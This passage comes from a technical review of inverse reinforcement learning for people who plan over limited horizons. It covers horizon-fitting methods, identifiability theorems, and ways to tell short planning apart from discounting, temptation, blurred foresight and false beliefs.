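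The new method was a large improvement over Google's previous rules, which combined the expected travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Its best route matched the traveller's whole route 15.9% more often for cars, a rise from about 43% of trips to about 50%, and 24.1% more often for mopeds and scooters. But the planning horizon contributed very little. In the nine cities where Barnes and colleagues compared methods for cars, the ten-step version matched 50.3% of routes and the best infinite-horizon version matched 50.1%. Most of the gain came from learning a detailed reward from a very large number of trips.

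Some of that reward corrects for errors in the map and doesn't reflect what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fit this behavior by assigning a large positive reward to the stretch with the gate. This improved the routes, but someone who read the reward as a list of preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers like the gate.

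### Letting the depth vary with the situation

A driver may look further ahead in heavy traffic than on an empty road. Kim and colleagues allowed for this in their method, state-conditional adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (SC-AIRL). They fitted it separately to each of 52 people who crossed simulated streets and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

The method has two stages. The first trains several planners with different depths on one shared reward function. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for drivers. The training is "adversarial" because it alternates between two tasks. The reward network learns to rate the participant's behavior above the planners', and the planners then learn to earn more of that reward, which makes them behave more like the participant.

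In the second stage, the reward and the planners stay fixed while another network, the router, learns how likely each depth is in each state:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × πₕ(a | s)

This is the same sum over depths as before, but the depth probabilities now depend on the state. The router sets them to make the participant's actions as probable as possible.

SC-AIRL learns the reward first and how the depth varies afterwards. While it learns the reward, it treats all depths as equally likely everywhere, so what the router later learns about the depths can't correct the reward. Kim and colleagues also tried training everything at once, but the predictions got worse. For pedestrians, the share of correct predictions on the data used for fitting fell from about 77% to between 72% and 73%. A likely reason is that the planners' training target moved whenever the router's depth estimates changed.

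To test the method, Kim and colleagues held back whole street maps and traffic scenarios. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, infinite horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies by state (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
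| Plain imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL did best among the methods that learn a reward, but plain imitation predicted people better in both tasks. This is unsurprising, because imitation is trained directly on the actions, which don't have to follow from a learned reward and a plan. The highway figure also needs some care, because participants did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out moments, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched plain imitation on this measure.

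Much of SC-AIRL's improvement over the standard method comes from averaging several planners rather than from varying the planning depth by situation. In one highway training run, the standard method scored 62.4% and SC-AIRL scored 72.0%. When Kim and colleagues kept the same planners but weighted every depth equally in every state, the score was 68.8%, so about two thirds of the gain remained without matching depth to situation. Averaging makes predictions less overconfident, which may help whether or not people vary how far they look ahead.

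Modelling the depth also changed the inferred reward much less than it did in the corridor. The rewards from SC-AIRL and the standard method correlated at 0.75 on average for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from two runs of SC-AIRL with different random starting points correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the assumption about planning altered the reward only a little more than rerunning SC-AIRL did.

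One explanation is that each planner relies on its critic to estimate the value of what comes after its horizon, so even the shallowest planner assigns some value to reaching the far side of the street. An observer would expect a bigger change in the reward if people had missed distant opportunities altogether. It remains unclear whether either method found what the participants really wanted, and Kim and colleagues do not treat the fitted reward as the true one.

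They also used the inferred depths to measure individual differences. Each person's depth shift was their average inferred depth near a vehicle minus their average in safer situations. On the highway, people with a larger shift tended to report more motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for task score.

The highway depth shift reproduced poorly when Kim and colleagues retrained the model on the same behaviour, with agreement of only 0.17 to 0.28 between runs. They averaged three runs to reduce the problem. Even so, a driver who appears to look much further ahead near other cars in one run may appear quite ordinary in the next.

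## When behaviour cannot separate a short horizon from a different reward

More data or more training runs can make an estimate vary less between runs, but they cannot distinguish two explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour. An explanation is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would single it out from the others the observer considers. Whether it is identifiable depends on what the observer assumes about the planner and the reward.

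### Any reward fits if the planner can be anything

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. Their observer knows the whole policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

They prove that this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Someone who always turns left in the corridor could value the right exit at a million, or hate both exits, and have a planner that turns left regardless. Watching the person in more places doesn't help, because the planner could produce whatever they do in each place.

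Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does in this situation, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose each exit could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2, which occurs when the assistant chooses an exit worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in that case, and one that favours either exit loses more on average if that exit is the one worth −1.

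The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores rewards looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and consider three odd pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
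- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

A few lines of code turn the policy into any of these odd pairs, so the pairs are hardly longer than the policy itself. No pair that explains the behaviour, not even the true one, can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy.

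Behaviour also cannot separate a person who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative. Suppose a person values the left exit at −5 and the right exit at −10, and chooses the three-step plan with the lowest total. Going left scores −5 and going right scores 0, so they go left. In this corridor and every other, they behave like the person who values the exits at 5 and 10 and chooses the three-step plan with the highest total. The two descriptions are about equally long, but an assistant that wrongly inferred the negative values would keep the person away from both exits.

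Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complicated than the odd ones. They argue that any sensible account of human bias needs a great deal of detail and that people disagree about what is rational. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

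### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observing behaviour cannot supply them. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

A model of limited planning makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the person chooses the plan with the highest total reward over some number of steps. This rules out planners that ignore rewards or seek low ones. It does not rule out the planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, because that is a depth-limited planner with a horizon of 1 and a leaf value of zero. The observer therefore still cannot rule out that the person in the corridor looks one step ahead and likes turning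 left.

So the observer also has to restrict the reward. In the corridor, the useful assumptions are that only the exits carry rewards and that an exit keeps its value when it is moved. Moving the exit could provide evidence for a short horizon rather than a low value only because of these assumptions. Without them, the person might like turning left when the right exit is five steps away and turning right when it is three steps away.

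Another option is to fix either the goal or the limits on thinking in advance, and infer only the other. Felso's participants played for known amounts of money, and Jarrett and colleagues specified what a doctor ought to want. With the goal fixed, both studies could infer the limits on thinking.

### Rewards that cancel along the way

Some differences between reward functions do not affect behaviour, so an observer cannot detect them even with exact knowledge of the planner. An important example is potential shaping, the reward shaping that gave short-sighted planners a stand-in for long-term value. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. When these terms are discounted and summed over a plan of h steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γʰΦ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀).

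For someone who plans to the end of the task, the term γʰΦ(sₕ) disappears too, because either the task ends in a state with zero potential or it goes on forever and γʰ shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every plan, so the person's choices don't change.

For a planner with horizon h and a fixed leaf value, the term γʰΦ(sₕ) remains, and it depends on where the plan stops. Suppose the potential in the corridor is twice the position number, so it is 4 at +2 and −2 at −1, and 0 once the trip is over. Each ordinary step to the right then gives a reward of 2, and each ordinary step to the left gives −2. The last step gives 7 through the left exit and 2 through the right one.

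| Reward function | Whole trip left | Whole trip right | First three steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| With shaping | −2 + 7 = 5 | 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

Someone who plans to the end goes right under both the original reward and the shaped one. Someone with a horizon of 3 and a leaf value of zero goes left under the original reward, because 5 is more than 0, and right under the shaped one, because 6 is more than 5. An observer who knows the horizon can therefore tell from the short-sighted person's choice, but not from the far-sighted person's, whether they enjoy walking to the right or only want what is behind the exit.

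An assistant that plans to the end with the same discount factor can ignore that difference, because both reward functions rank all complete trips in the same way. An observer who wrongly assumes that a short-sighted person plans to the end has a more serious problem. Such an observer can always find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly:

R′(s, a) = r(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of Vₕ(s′) − Vₕ₋₁(s′))

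The subtracted term is how much better the next state looks when the person can see one step further. To derive the formula, suppose a full planner's Q-values equal the person's h-step values Qₕ. The next state is then worth Vₕ(s′) to the full planner, so the reward must be Qₕ(s, a) − γ E[Vₕ(s′)]. Substituting r(s, a) + γ E[Vₕ₋₁(s′)] for Qₕ(s, a) gives the formula.

In the corridor with a horizon of 3, the subtracted term is zero except at two positions. At +1 the third step of lookahead reaches the left exit, which adds 5, and at +2 it reaches the right exit, which adds 10. The observer infers the correct rewards for both exits, but also infers a penalty of 5 for entering +1 and 10 for entering +2. Under this reward, walking to the right exit is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so an assistant using it would go left. The observer has mistaken the limit of the person's foresight for a dislike of two positions,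 yet the inferred reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly from every position, with or without Boltzmann noise.

An observer who allows rewards only at the exits cannot make this particular mistake, but can still underestimate the right exit.

### How much harm a wrong discount factor can do

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how much error a wrong behavioural model can cause in the inferred reward function. It uses a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

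Theorem 4 of Skalse and Abate covers any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including optimal planning and the Boltzmann model. If the observer assumes a discount factor that differs from the person's, even slightly, the observer cannot guarantee an error below any threshold smaller than 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions that far apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. The theorem requires that actions have some effect on what happens next, but it holds for any reward function.

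The reason lies in the cancellation. If the person's factor is γ₂ and the observer's is γ₁, then

γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s′)

Shaping with γ₂ does not change the person's behaviour. Under the observer's discount factor, however, only the part in brackets cancels, and the rest is a real reward or penalty for entering s′. If the person's factor is 0.98 and the observer's is 0.99, a potential of 1,000 leaves a penalty of 10. If the person's factor is 0.9899 instead, a potential of 100,000 leaves the same penalty.

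Adding a very large potential-shaping term to a reward, or subtracting it, gives two rewards that produce identical behaviour, and either could be the true one. The distance between them, measured with the observer's discount factor, is almost 1, so any single estimate must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

This worst case requires enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If only the exits carry rewards, a small error in the discount factor has little effect on the inferred rewards. Suppose the right exit is worth 10 and is three steps further away than the left exit. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between them when the left exit is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.89 would infer that the right exit is worth 7.29 / 0.89³, or about 10.3.

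Skalse and Abate suggest getting around their result by restricting the possible rewards, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. If the person dislikes part of the corridor, an observer who considers only rewards for the exits has excluded the true reward.

Theorem 4 also doesn't directly apply to an observer who assumes a horizon of 4 for someone with a horizon of 3. Potential shaping can change what these planners do, as it did in the corridor, so they don't meet the theorem's condition. The mismatch can still mislead the observer, as the two unpleasant stretches of corridor show, but the theorem doesn't establish how badly.

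A wrong sensitivity β in the Boltzmann model does less harm than a wrong horizon or discount factor, because it scales near and distant rewards alike instead of changing their relative weight. If the observer has everything else right but assumes a β twice as high as the true one, every inferred difference in value is half as large, and the order of the policies stays the same. In the first corridor example, changing β changed the right exit's estimated value only because the observer had fixed the left exit at 5, and the ranking of the exits stayed the same.

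### When rewards stop counting after a few steps

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), lets the weight on a reward depend on its delay in any way. One of their examples, "bounded planning", gives a weight of 1 to rewards up to n steps away and 0 to later ones. They count the immediate reward as zero steps away, so the person with a horizon of 3 has n = 2.

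Such people can change their minds, and Skalse and Abate model three ways of handling this. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan, a sophisticated agent foresees its changes of mind, and a naive agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to. The person in the corridor is naive in this sense. The naive version of bounded planning with Boltzmann noise is the same as the depth-limited planner with a leaf value of zero.

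For naive agents in tasks that are sure to end, they prove that behaviour determines the reward function up to one free number for each state. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a naive bounded planner if switching between them shifts all the h-step action values within each state by the same amount. A full planner's behaviour also leaves one free number per state, but short-sighted behaviour distinguishes some reward functions that far-sighted behaviour does not, and vice versa.

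This matters for an assistant meant to plan further ahead than the person does. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 8 that, for any two discount functions that differ somewhere within the longest possible episode, there is a task in which some reward functions produce the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. They mention bounded planning as a case in which the reward can be too ambiguous to work out what a Boltzmann planner with exponential discounting would do.

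For example, suppose the corridor is replaced by two one-way passages, so the person's first step settles where they will end up. The left passage leads to a prize after two steps and the right one after five. Someone with a horizon of 3 and a leaf value of zero doesn't see the prize on the right while they still have a choice, so they behave the same way whether it is worth 1 or 1,000 to them. An assistant planning to the end needs to know that value but can't infer it from the person's behaviour, even if it knows their horizon.

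In the ordinary corridor, the person can turn round. If they drift to +2, they can see the right exit and still go back, so their choices there are evidence of how much they value that exit.

Theorem 9 extends the problem to nearly all tasks that are sure to end, but only if the two discount functions give the next reward a different weight relative to the immediate one. A bounded planner with n of at least 1 gives both rewards a weight of 1, and so does a full planner who doesn't discount. The theorem therefore applies to an assistant with a discount factor of 0.99, but not to one that doesn't discount.

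### Several people, or several layouts

Once the observer has restricted which planners people might be using, watching them in more than one situation helps narrow down their reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity of the reward.

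Observing several demonstrators can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* cites work on noisy planners who share a reward function but have different discount factors. If the observer knows the discount factors, two such planners can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Potential shaping that cancels for one planner leaves a remainder of (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s′) for the other. This term caused the problem in Theorem 4, but here it lets the observer detect a difference in reward that the first planner's behaviour hides.

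The observer usually doesn't know the demonstrators' discount factors. The study therefore tested combinations of factors, in steps of 0.01, in three small simulated tasks, and checked whether any reward function could reproduce all the demonstrators' behaviour. With three demonstrators, only the true factors allowed such a reward function in each task. With two demonstrators, tested in one task, every pair of factors allowed one, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly in new tasks.

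A third person helps because each extra demonstrator adds more equations than unknowns. In a task with 100 states and four actions, one more person adds 400 equations but only 101 unknowns, which are their discount factor and the value they expect from each state. Some of the equations may be redundant, so a third person may still not be enough to separate the reward from the discount factors.

The test was also favourable because the observer knew each policy exactly, the reward depended only on the state, and the demonstrators all wanted the same things. Real people who differ in patience may well differ in what they want too. The demonstrators differed in their discount factors rather than their cut-offs.

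Rawat and Rust describe identification as a problem that inverse reinforcement learning shares with dynamic discrete choice in economics. Economists often approach it with an exclusion condition, which requires a variable that changes future outcomes without changing the reward for the current choice.

The distance to an exit can play this role. Suppose the observer knows that the person plans to the end but doesn't know their discount factor, γ, or the right exit's worth, R. The observer raises the worth of the left exit until the person switches to it. If this happens at 7.29, then Rγ³ = 7.29, which fits a patient person who values the right exit at 7.29 as well as an impatient one who values it more. The observer then moves the right exit two steps closer and finds that the person switches at 9, so Rγ = 9. Dividing the first equation by the second gives γ² = 0.81, so γ is 0.9 and R is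 10.

The condition fails if walking is tiring. In that case, moving the exit saves effort as well as time, so the observer will mistake some of the person's tiredness for impatience.

### Tasks that show how far someone looks

Researchers can also choose a task that will reveal the horizon. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* compares versions of the Mouselab task, in which a planner pays to click on locations and uncover hidden amounts before choosing a path. Each click cost 1, and each location held −4, −2, 2 or 4. The paths formed a tree that split in two at each level.

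The participants were simulated planners with a horizon of 1, 2 or 3 that could remember only the last two amounts they had uncovered. The observer knew the rewards and the memory limit, and inferred the horizon from five rounds of play. The table shows how often the most probable horizon was correct, first in a single set of tests and then averaged over repeated simulations.

| Levels in the tree | Single set of tests | Repeated simulations |
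|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 65% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | 67% | 72% |

In the two-level tree, the observer did no better than guessing among the three horizons. Deeper trees gave more information, but with diminishing gains. The perfect score with five levels may be unreliable, because every figure in that column is a multiple of a third, as would happen with only one data set per horizon. The repeated simulations are more reliable, and even in those the observer was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

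In a further test, the observer also had to infer whether the planner could remember two amounts or five, which made six combinations. On the two-level tree, the observer identified one combination perfectly, a horizon of 1 with a memory of two. The study suggests from this result that small tasks can be enough to identify simple strategies. But overall accuracy on that tree was only one in six, the same as an observer would score by naming that combination every time.

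In these results, the observer already knows the reward and recovers the horizon of simulated planners that exactly match its assumptions. An observer could measure someone's horizon in a game with a known reward, then use it to infer their preferences elsewhere. This would work only if the person looked equally far ahead in both settings, but people seem to adjust their planning depth to the task.

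### Why the best-fitting horizon may not be the person's

Trying several horizons and keeping the one that predicts best may not avoid these difficulties, because that horizon can be too short. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) shows why, using discount factors and treating a smaller factor as a shorter horizon.

When data are limited, a longer horizon gives the observer more ways to fit accidents of the sample. Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the demonstrator's, and this limit has two parts:

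[2M / (1 − γ̂)²] × √[ln(S × Π / 2δ) / 2N] + M(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

Here γ₀ is the demonstrator's discount factor, γ̂ is the observer's, M is the largest possible reward, N is the number of observed choices and S is the number of states. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The limit's first part comes from estimating the reward with too little data and grows with γ̂. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor and shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The sum can therefore be smallest when γ̂ is below γ₀.

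The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100M. If the observer also uses 0.99, the first term is multiplied by 20,000M. On a grid of 100 cells with δ at 5%, the observer would need to see well over 100,000 choices to bring the formula's limit below 100M.

The claim that a short horizon allows fewer policies also depends on restricting the reward. If the observer can assign a reward to any action in any state, even a planner that looks one step ahead can reproduce every policy, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair. The count in Xu and colleagues' theorem makes sense only if we hold fixed which action has the highest immediate reward in each state.

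Their experiments show the effect more directly. They adapted two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning and tested them on four kinds of simulated grid task, in which every demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.99. For each discount factor they tried in learning, they counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's. The factor that produced the fewest such states was below 0.99 in all four tasks, with both methods and at every amount of data.

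The best factor was high when data were very scarce, because looking ahead let the method predict what the demonstrator would do in nearby unobserved states. It fell with a moderate amount of data, when overfitting mattered most, then rose again as data increased further. With plentiful data, one of the methods made few errors even with a very small factor, since it could copy the demonstrator state by state.

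Xu and colleagues also chose the factor by cross-validation, fitting the reward to 80% of the observed choices and testing each factor on the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing the factor with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, and better than using the true factor. The method is good for predicting actions, but the demonstrators' patience never changed, so the best factor changed only with the amount of data the observer had. In every task, an observer who treated the best factor as a measure of patience would have judged the demonstrators less patient than they were.

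## Errors put down to the wrong cause, and the tests that tell causes apart

A fitted horizon can also be too short because the person's mistakes have nothing to do with how far ahead they plan. If a short horizon is the only source of error in the observer's model, the observer will attribute every choice that looks shortsighted to it.

The original corridor has an exit worth 5 two steps to the left and an exit worth 10 five steps to the right. A person might go left because they are impatient, tempted, unable to picture the distant exit clearly, mistaken about it, not paying attention to it, forgetful, or used to going left, or they might simply prefer the left exit. An observer can't tell these causes apart by watching the person in that corridor alone, and no amount of behaviour is enough without some assumptions about the person. But an observer who has written each cause down as a model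 can rule out many of them by changing the corridor and seeing what the person does.

### Changing the stakes and the delay

Two people can each see both exits. One discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward by 0.75 for each step of delay. The other discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + 2t). Both go left, as does the person with a horizon of 3 and a leaf value of zero. The table lists the value each person assigns to the left and right exits from the starting point, in that order, and which way each person goes.

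| Person | Original corridor | Right exit raised to 100 | Both exits two steps further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 3 | 5 and 0: left | 5 and 0: left | 0 and 0: no preference |
| Exponential, 0.75 | 2.8 and 2.4: left | 2.8 and 23.7: right | 1.6 and 1.3: left |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 2t) | 1 and 0.91: left | 1 and 9.1: right | 0.56 and 0.67: right |

Both discounters know about the 10 and turn left because they have decided it isn't worth the wait. An observer who fitted a planning horizon to either of them would find that any value from two to four steps predicts the left turn, and would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't know about the 10. An assistant acting on that conclusion would steer them to the right-hand exit to help them.

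Raising the right exit's reward to 100 reveals the mistake, because both discounters then switch to that exit and the person with the fixed horizon doesn't. But a switch doesn't prove that the person discounts, since someone who weighs the effort of thinking may also go right when the possible reward is large enough. Multiplying both original rewards by ten separates these two explanations better. The ratio between the discounted rewards stays the same, so the discounters still go left, while a person who had found it too much trouble to check the right exit may now check it.

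Telling the person about the new prize, which the experimenter has to do, may also alert someone who had overlooked or forgotten the exit. The experimenter should therefore announce the value of both exits in every version of the task, including the original.

Lengthening both arms of the corridor by the same amount distinguishes an exponential discounter from a hyperbolic one. The exponential discounter's choice stays the same, which is why, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out, exponential discounting can't capture some of the preference reversals seen in people and animals. A hyperbolic discounter gives the same three-step gap less weight when both exits are far away, and now prefers the 10.

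For the person with the short horizon, the observer should record the first step as well as the exit. This person can see neither exit from the start, so the first step is equally likely to go left or right. If they keep moving at random until an exit is within three steps, they will end up at the left exit four times in five, because that exit comes into view one step left of the start and the other comes into view four steps to the right. An observer who counted only exits could easily mistake this person for an exponential discounter.

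People's preferences do reverse as hyperbolic discounting predicts. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, describes an experiment with thirsty volunteers. Offered some juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When the choice was juice in 20 minutes or twice as much in 25, only 30% chose the smaller amount. Neither an exponential discounter nor a planner with a cut-off and a leaf value of zero would switch to the larger amount because both options were delayed by 20 minutes.

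The same problem can affect models that let the horizon vary. Kim and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 for everyone, so a pedestrian's impatience can show up only in the inferred reward or the inferred depth. The inferred depths correlate with anxiety and motor impulsivity, but those correlations can't show whether anxious or impulsive people actually look a different distance ahead. The pedestrians also took a separate test of delay discounting, and a measurement like that could help researchers set the discount factor before they estimate depth.

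### Temptation

Suppose we add a shared two-step passage leading to the old starting point and keep the two arms unchanged. At the entrance, the hyperbolic discounter faces delays of four and seven steps and plans to go right. Two steps later, the delays are two and five, and they go left. An observer who sees only the path taken records another left turn.

A sophisticated discounter foresees this change of mind and may ask somebody to lock the left exit to prevent it. A naive discounter or a planner with a short horizon would see no reason to ask.

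Evans and colleagues built observers that consider both kinds of discounter. In their main example, a walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes close to a doughnut shop and goes in. Each place has an immediate payoff and a delayed one, so doughnuts can be pleasant now and regrettable later. Another branch of the doughnut shop is slightly nearer to the walker's starting point, so this route would be an odd choice for someone who had wanted a doughnut all along.

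Under the observer's model, the walker is either very erratic or a naive discounter. A naive discounter must value the café more than the doughnut, or they wouldn't have set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. A cut-off with a leaf value of zero does not easily explain this walk, because nothing beyond the horizon could have drawn the walker towards the café.

Another walker avoids the tempting shop by taking a longer route to the café. A sophisticated discounter would do this, but a depth-limited planner never makes a detour to protect itself from its own later choices. The long route also passes a noodle shop, however, so another possible explanation is that the walker went there first, not knowing it was closed.

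Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. One group of 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had been shown two earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other, wrote their own explanations without this background, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The walks were nearly the same for both groups, so much of the difference came from the background information.

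In the last experiment, the walker chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a probability of 59% that the walker really preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency would infer a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of 7 percentage points puts an even split within range, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of nearly 14 points for 50 people. The result shows that many people don't just treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one, but it is weak evidence that most people share the model's conclusion.

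#### Putting something off until the last day

An observer with the wrong model can mistake procrastination for indifference. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a person who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. It compares an observer who assumes noisy but optimal planning with one who allows for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of delay, the first observer was very confident that the person didn't care about the task, while the second never became confident of this.

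Someone can care about a task and still put it off. Suppose the work has a utility of −1, a reward of 2.5 arrives a day after the work, and the person weights anything t days away by 1/(1 + t). Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33. So the person waits, and makes the same comparison the next day. On the last day the choice is between 0.25 and nothing, so they do the work.

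A short fixed planning horizon can't explain why someone puts a task off and then finishes it at the last minute, even though the delay looks shortsighted. The reward always comes one day after the work, so a horizon too short to include it on the first day would also be too short on the ninth.

#### Two sets of wants

Another way to model temptation is to give the person two reward functions. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) bases them on the psychological distinction between a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. The automatic system's reward is 1 for a doughnut and 0 for a kale smoothie, while the deliberate system's is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the smoothie. Overriding the automatic choice takes self-control, which subtracts ψ from the deliberate system's reward. When both snacks are available,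 the smoothie is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

If a person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the automatic system discounts the doughnut more steeply, which makes it easier to resist. With discount factors of 0.6 for the automatic system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, the person can commit to the smoothie for any ψ up to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would eat the doughnut today and order the smoothie for tomorrow.

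Peysakhovich simulated people like this on a grid, with a ψ of 5. Those who started far enough from the doughnut walked around it to reach the smoothie, and those who started close to it ate it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked doughnuts, even with the true discount factors and plenty of data. An assistant using that result would offer them a doughnut rather than nothing, although their deliberate system would prefer nothing.

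An observer who allowed for two systems could still get the person's preferences wrong. The automatic system can be naive, expecting to get its way later, or sophisticated. An observer who assumed it was sophisticated still ranked the snacks correctly when it was naive, but one who assumed it was naive got the preferences wrong when it was sophisticated. The method also assumes that the deliberate system's preferences are the person's own, which is plausible for dieting but can't be established from the behaviour alone.

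### Blurred foresight

A perfectly patient person may still undervalue a distant exit because they can't picture it clearly, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model of noisy forecasts. If the prior mean is zero and the noise variance grows by twice the prior variance with each step, the person's average forecast gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + 2t), the same as the hyperbolic discounter's. This person usually goes left in the original corridor and usually switches in both the stakes test and the delay test.

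Gabaix and Laibson prove that one kind of observer would mistake the blurring entirely for discounting. Their "confused social scientist" knows everything about the choices except how the person discounts, and fits a standard model of discounting with random noise. The scientist estimates a discount function that matches the blurring, although the person doesn't discount at all.

One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would cost 2 and hitting the pothole would cost 4, but most potholes are small and this one is hard to make out. If drivers expect a typical pothole to cost 1 and the noise has nine times the prior variance, they forecast a cost of 1.3 on average, so the typical driver drives straight on. The driver makes this mistake by underestimating the damage, not by caring less about it because it lies in the future.

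The difference matters to an observer because a forecasting failure doesn't show what the person wants. Gabaix and Laibson suggest looking at whether people want commitment. People with blurred foresight change their minds as the options come closer, but they see this as an improvement and wouldn't want anyone to lock the left exit. A sophisticated discounter might want it locked, but a naive one wouldn't, so accepting the lock is good evidence of temptation, while the observer learns little from a refusal. Gabaix and Laibson say that most experiments find only a weak taste for commitment and little willingness to pay for it, which fits blurred foresight and naivety equally well.

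A change of mind is also weaker evidence of temptation than it looks. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study experiments in which people choose, receive more information and choose again. If preferences are single-peaked, meaning that options get steadily worse on either side of a favourite, researchers can reject time consistency from such data only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which experiments rarely find. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify inconsistency when they can measure in money how strongly people prefer one option to another, so it would help to ask the person, both in advance and at the junction, how much money would make them switch.

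If blurred foresight makes people impatient, anything that improves their forecasting should also make them more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people divided an unpleasant task between now and later, and those given an extra hour to decide chose more patiently. In other research they cite, monkeys facing an abstract choice on a screen acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% a second, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with similar delays. A fixed taste for early rewards wouldn't vary so much with how the choice was presented. In a third study, teaching older workers about the benefits of delaying their Social Security claims raised the share still working a year later by four percentage points.

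These tests separate blurred foresight from impatience better than they separate it from limited search, because extra time also lets people search further. One prediction is more distinctive. The forecasts drift towards whatever the person expects of such things in general, which needn't be zero. If they expect exits to be worth about 8, an exit worth 5 will look like 7.4 from two steps away and 7.7 from five. A disappointing option then looks better from a distance, which neither form of discounting could produce. (A cut-off could, but only with a generous leaf value.)

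### False beliefs

Suppose the person plans well, is patient and wants the 10, but believes that the right exit is locked. They go left in the original corridor, when the right exit is worth 100, and when both exits are further away. Someone who had never heard of the right exit would make the same choices.

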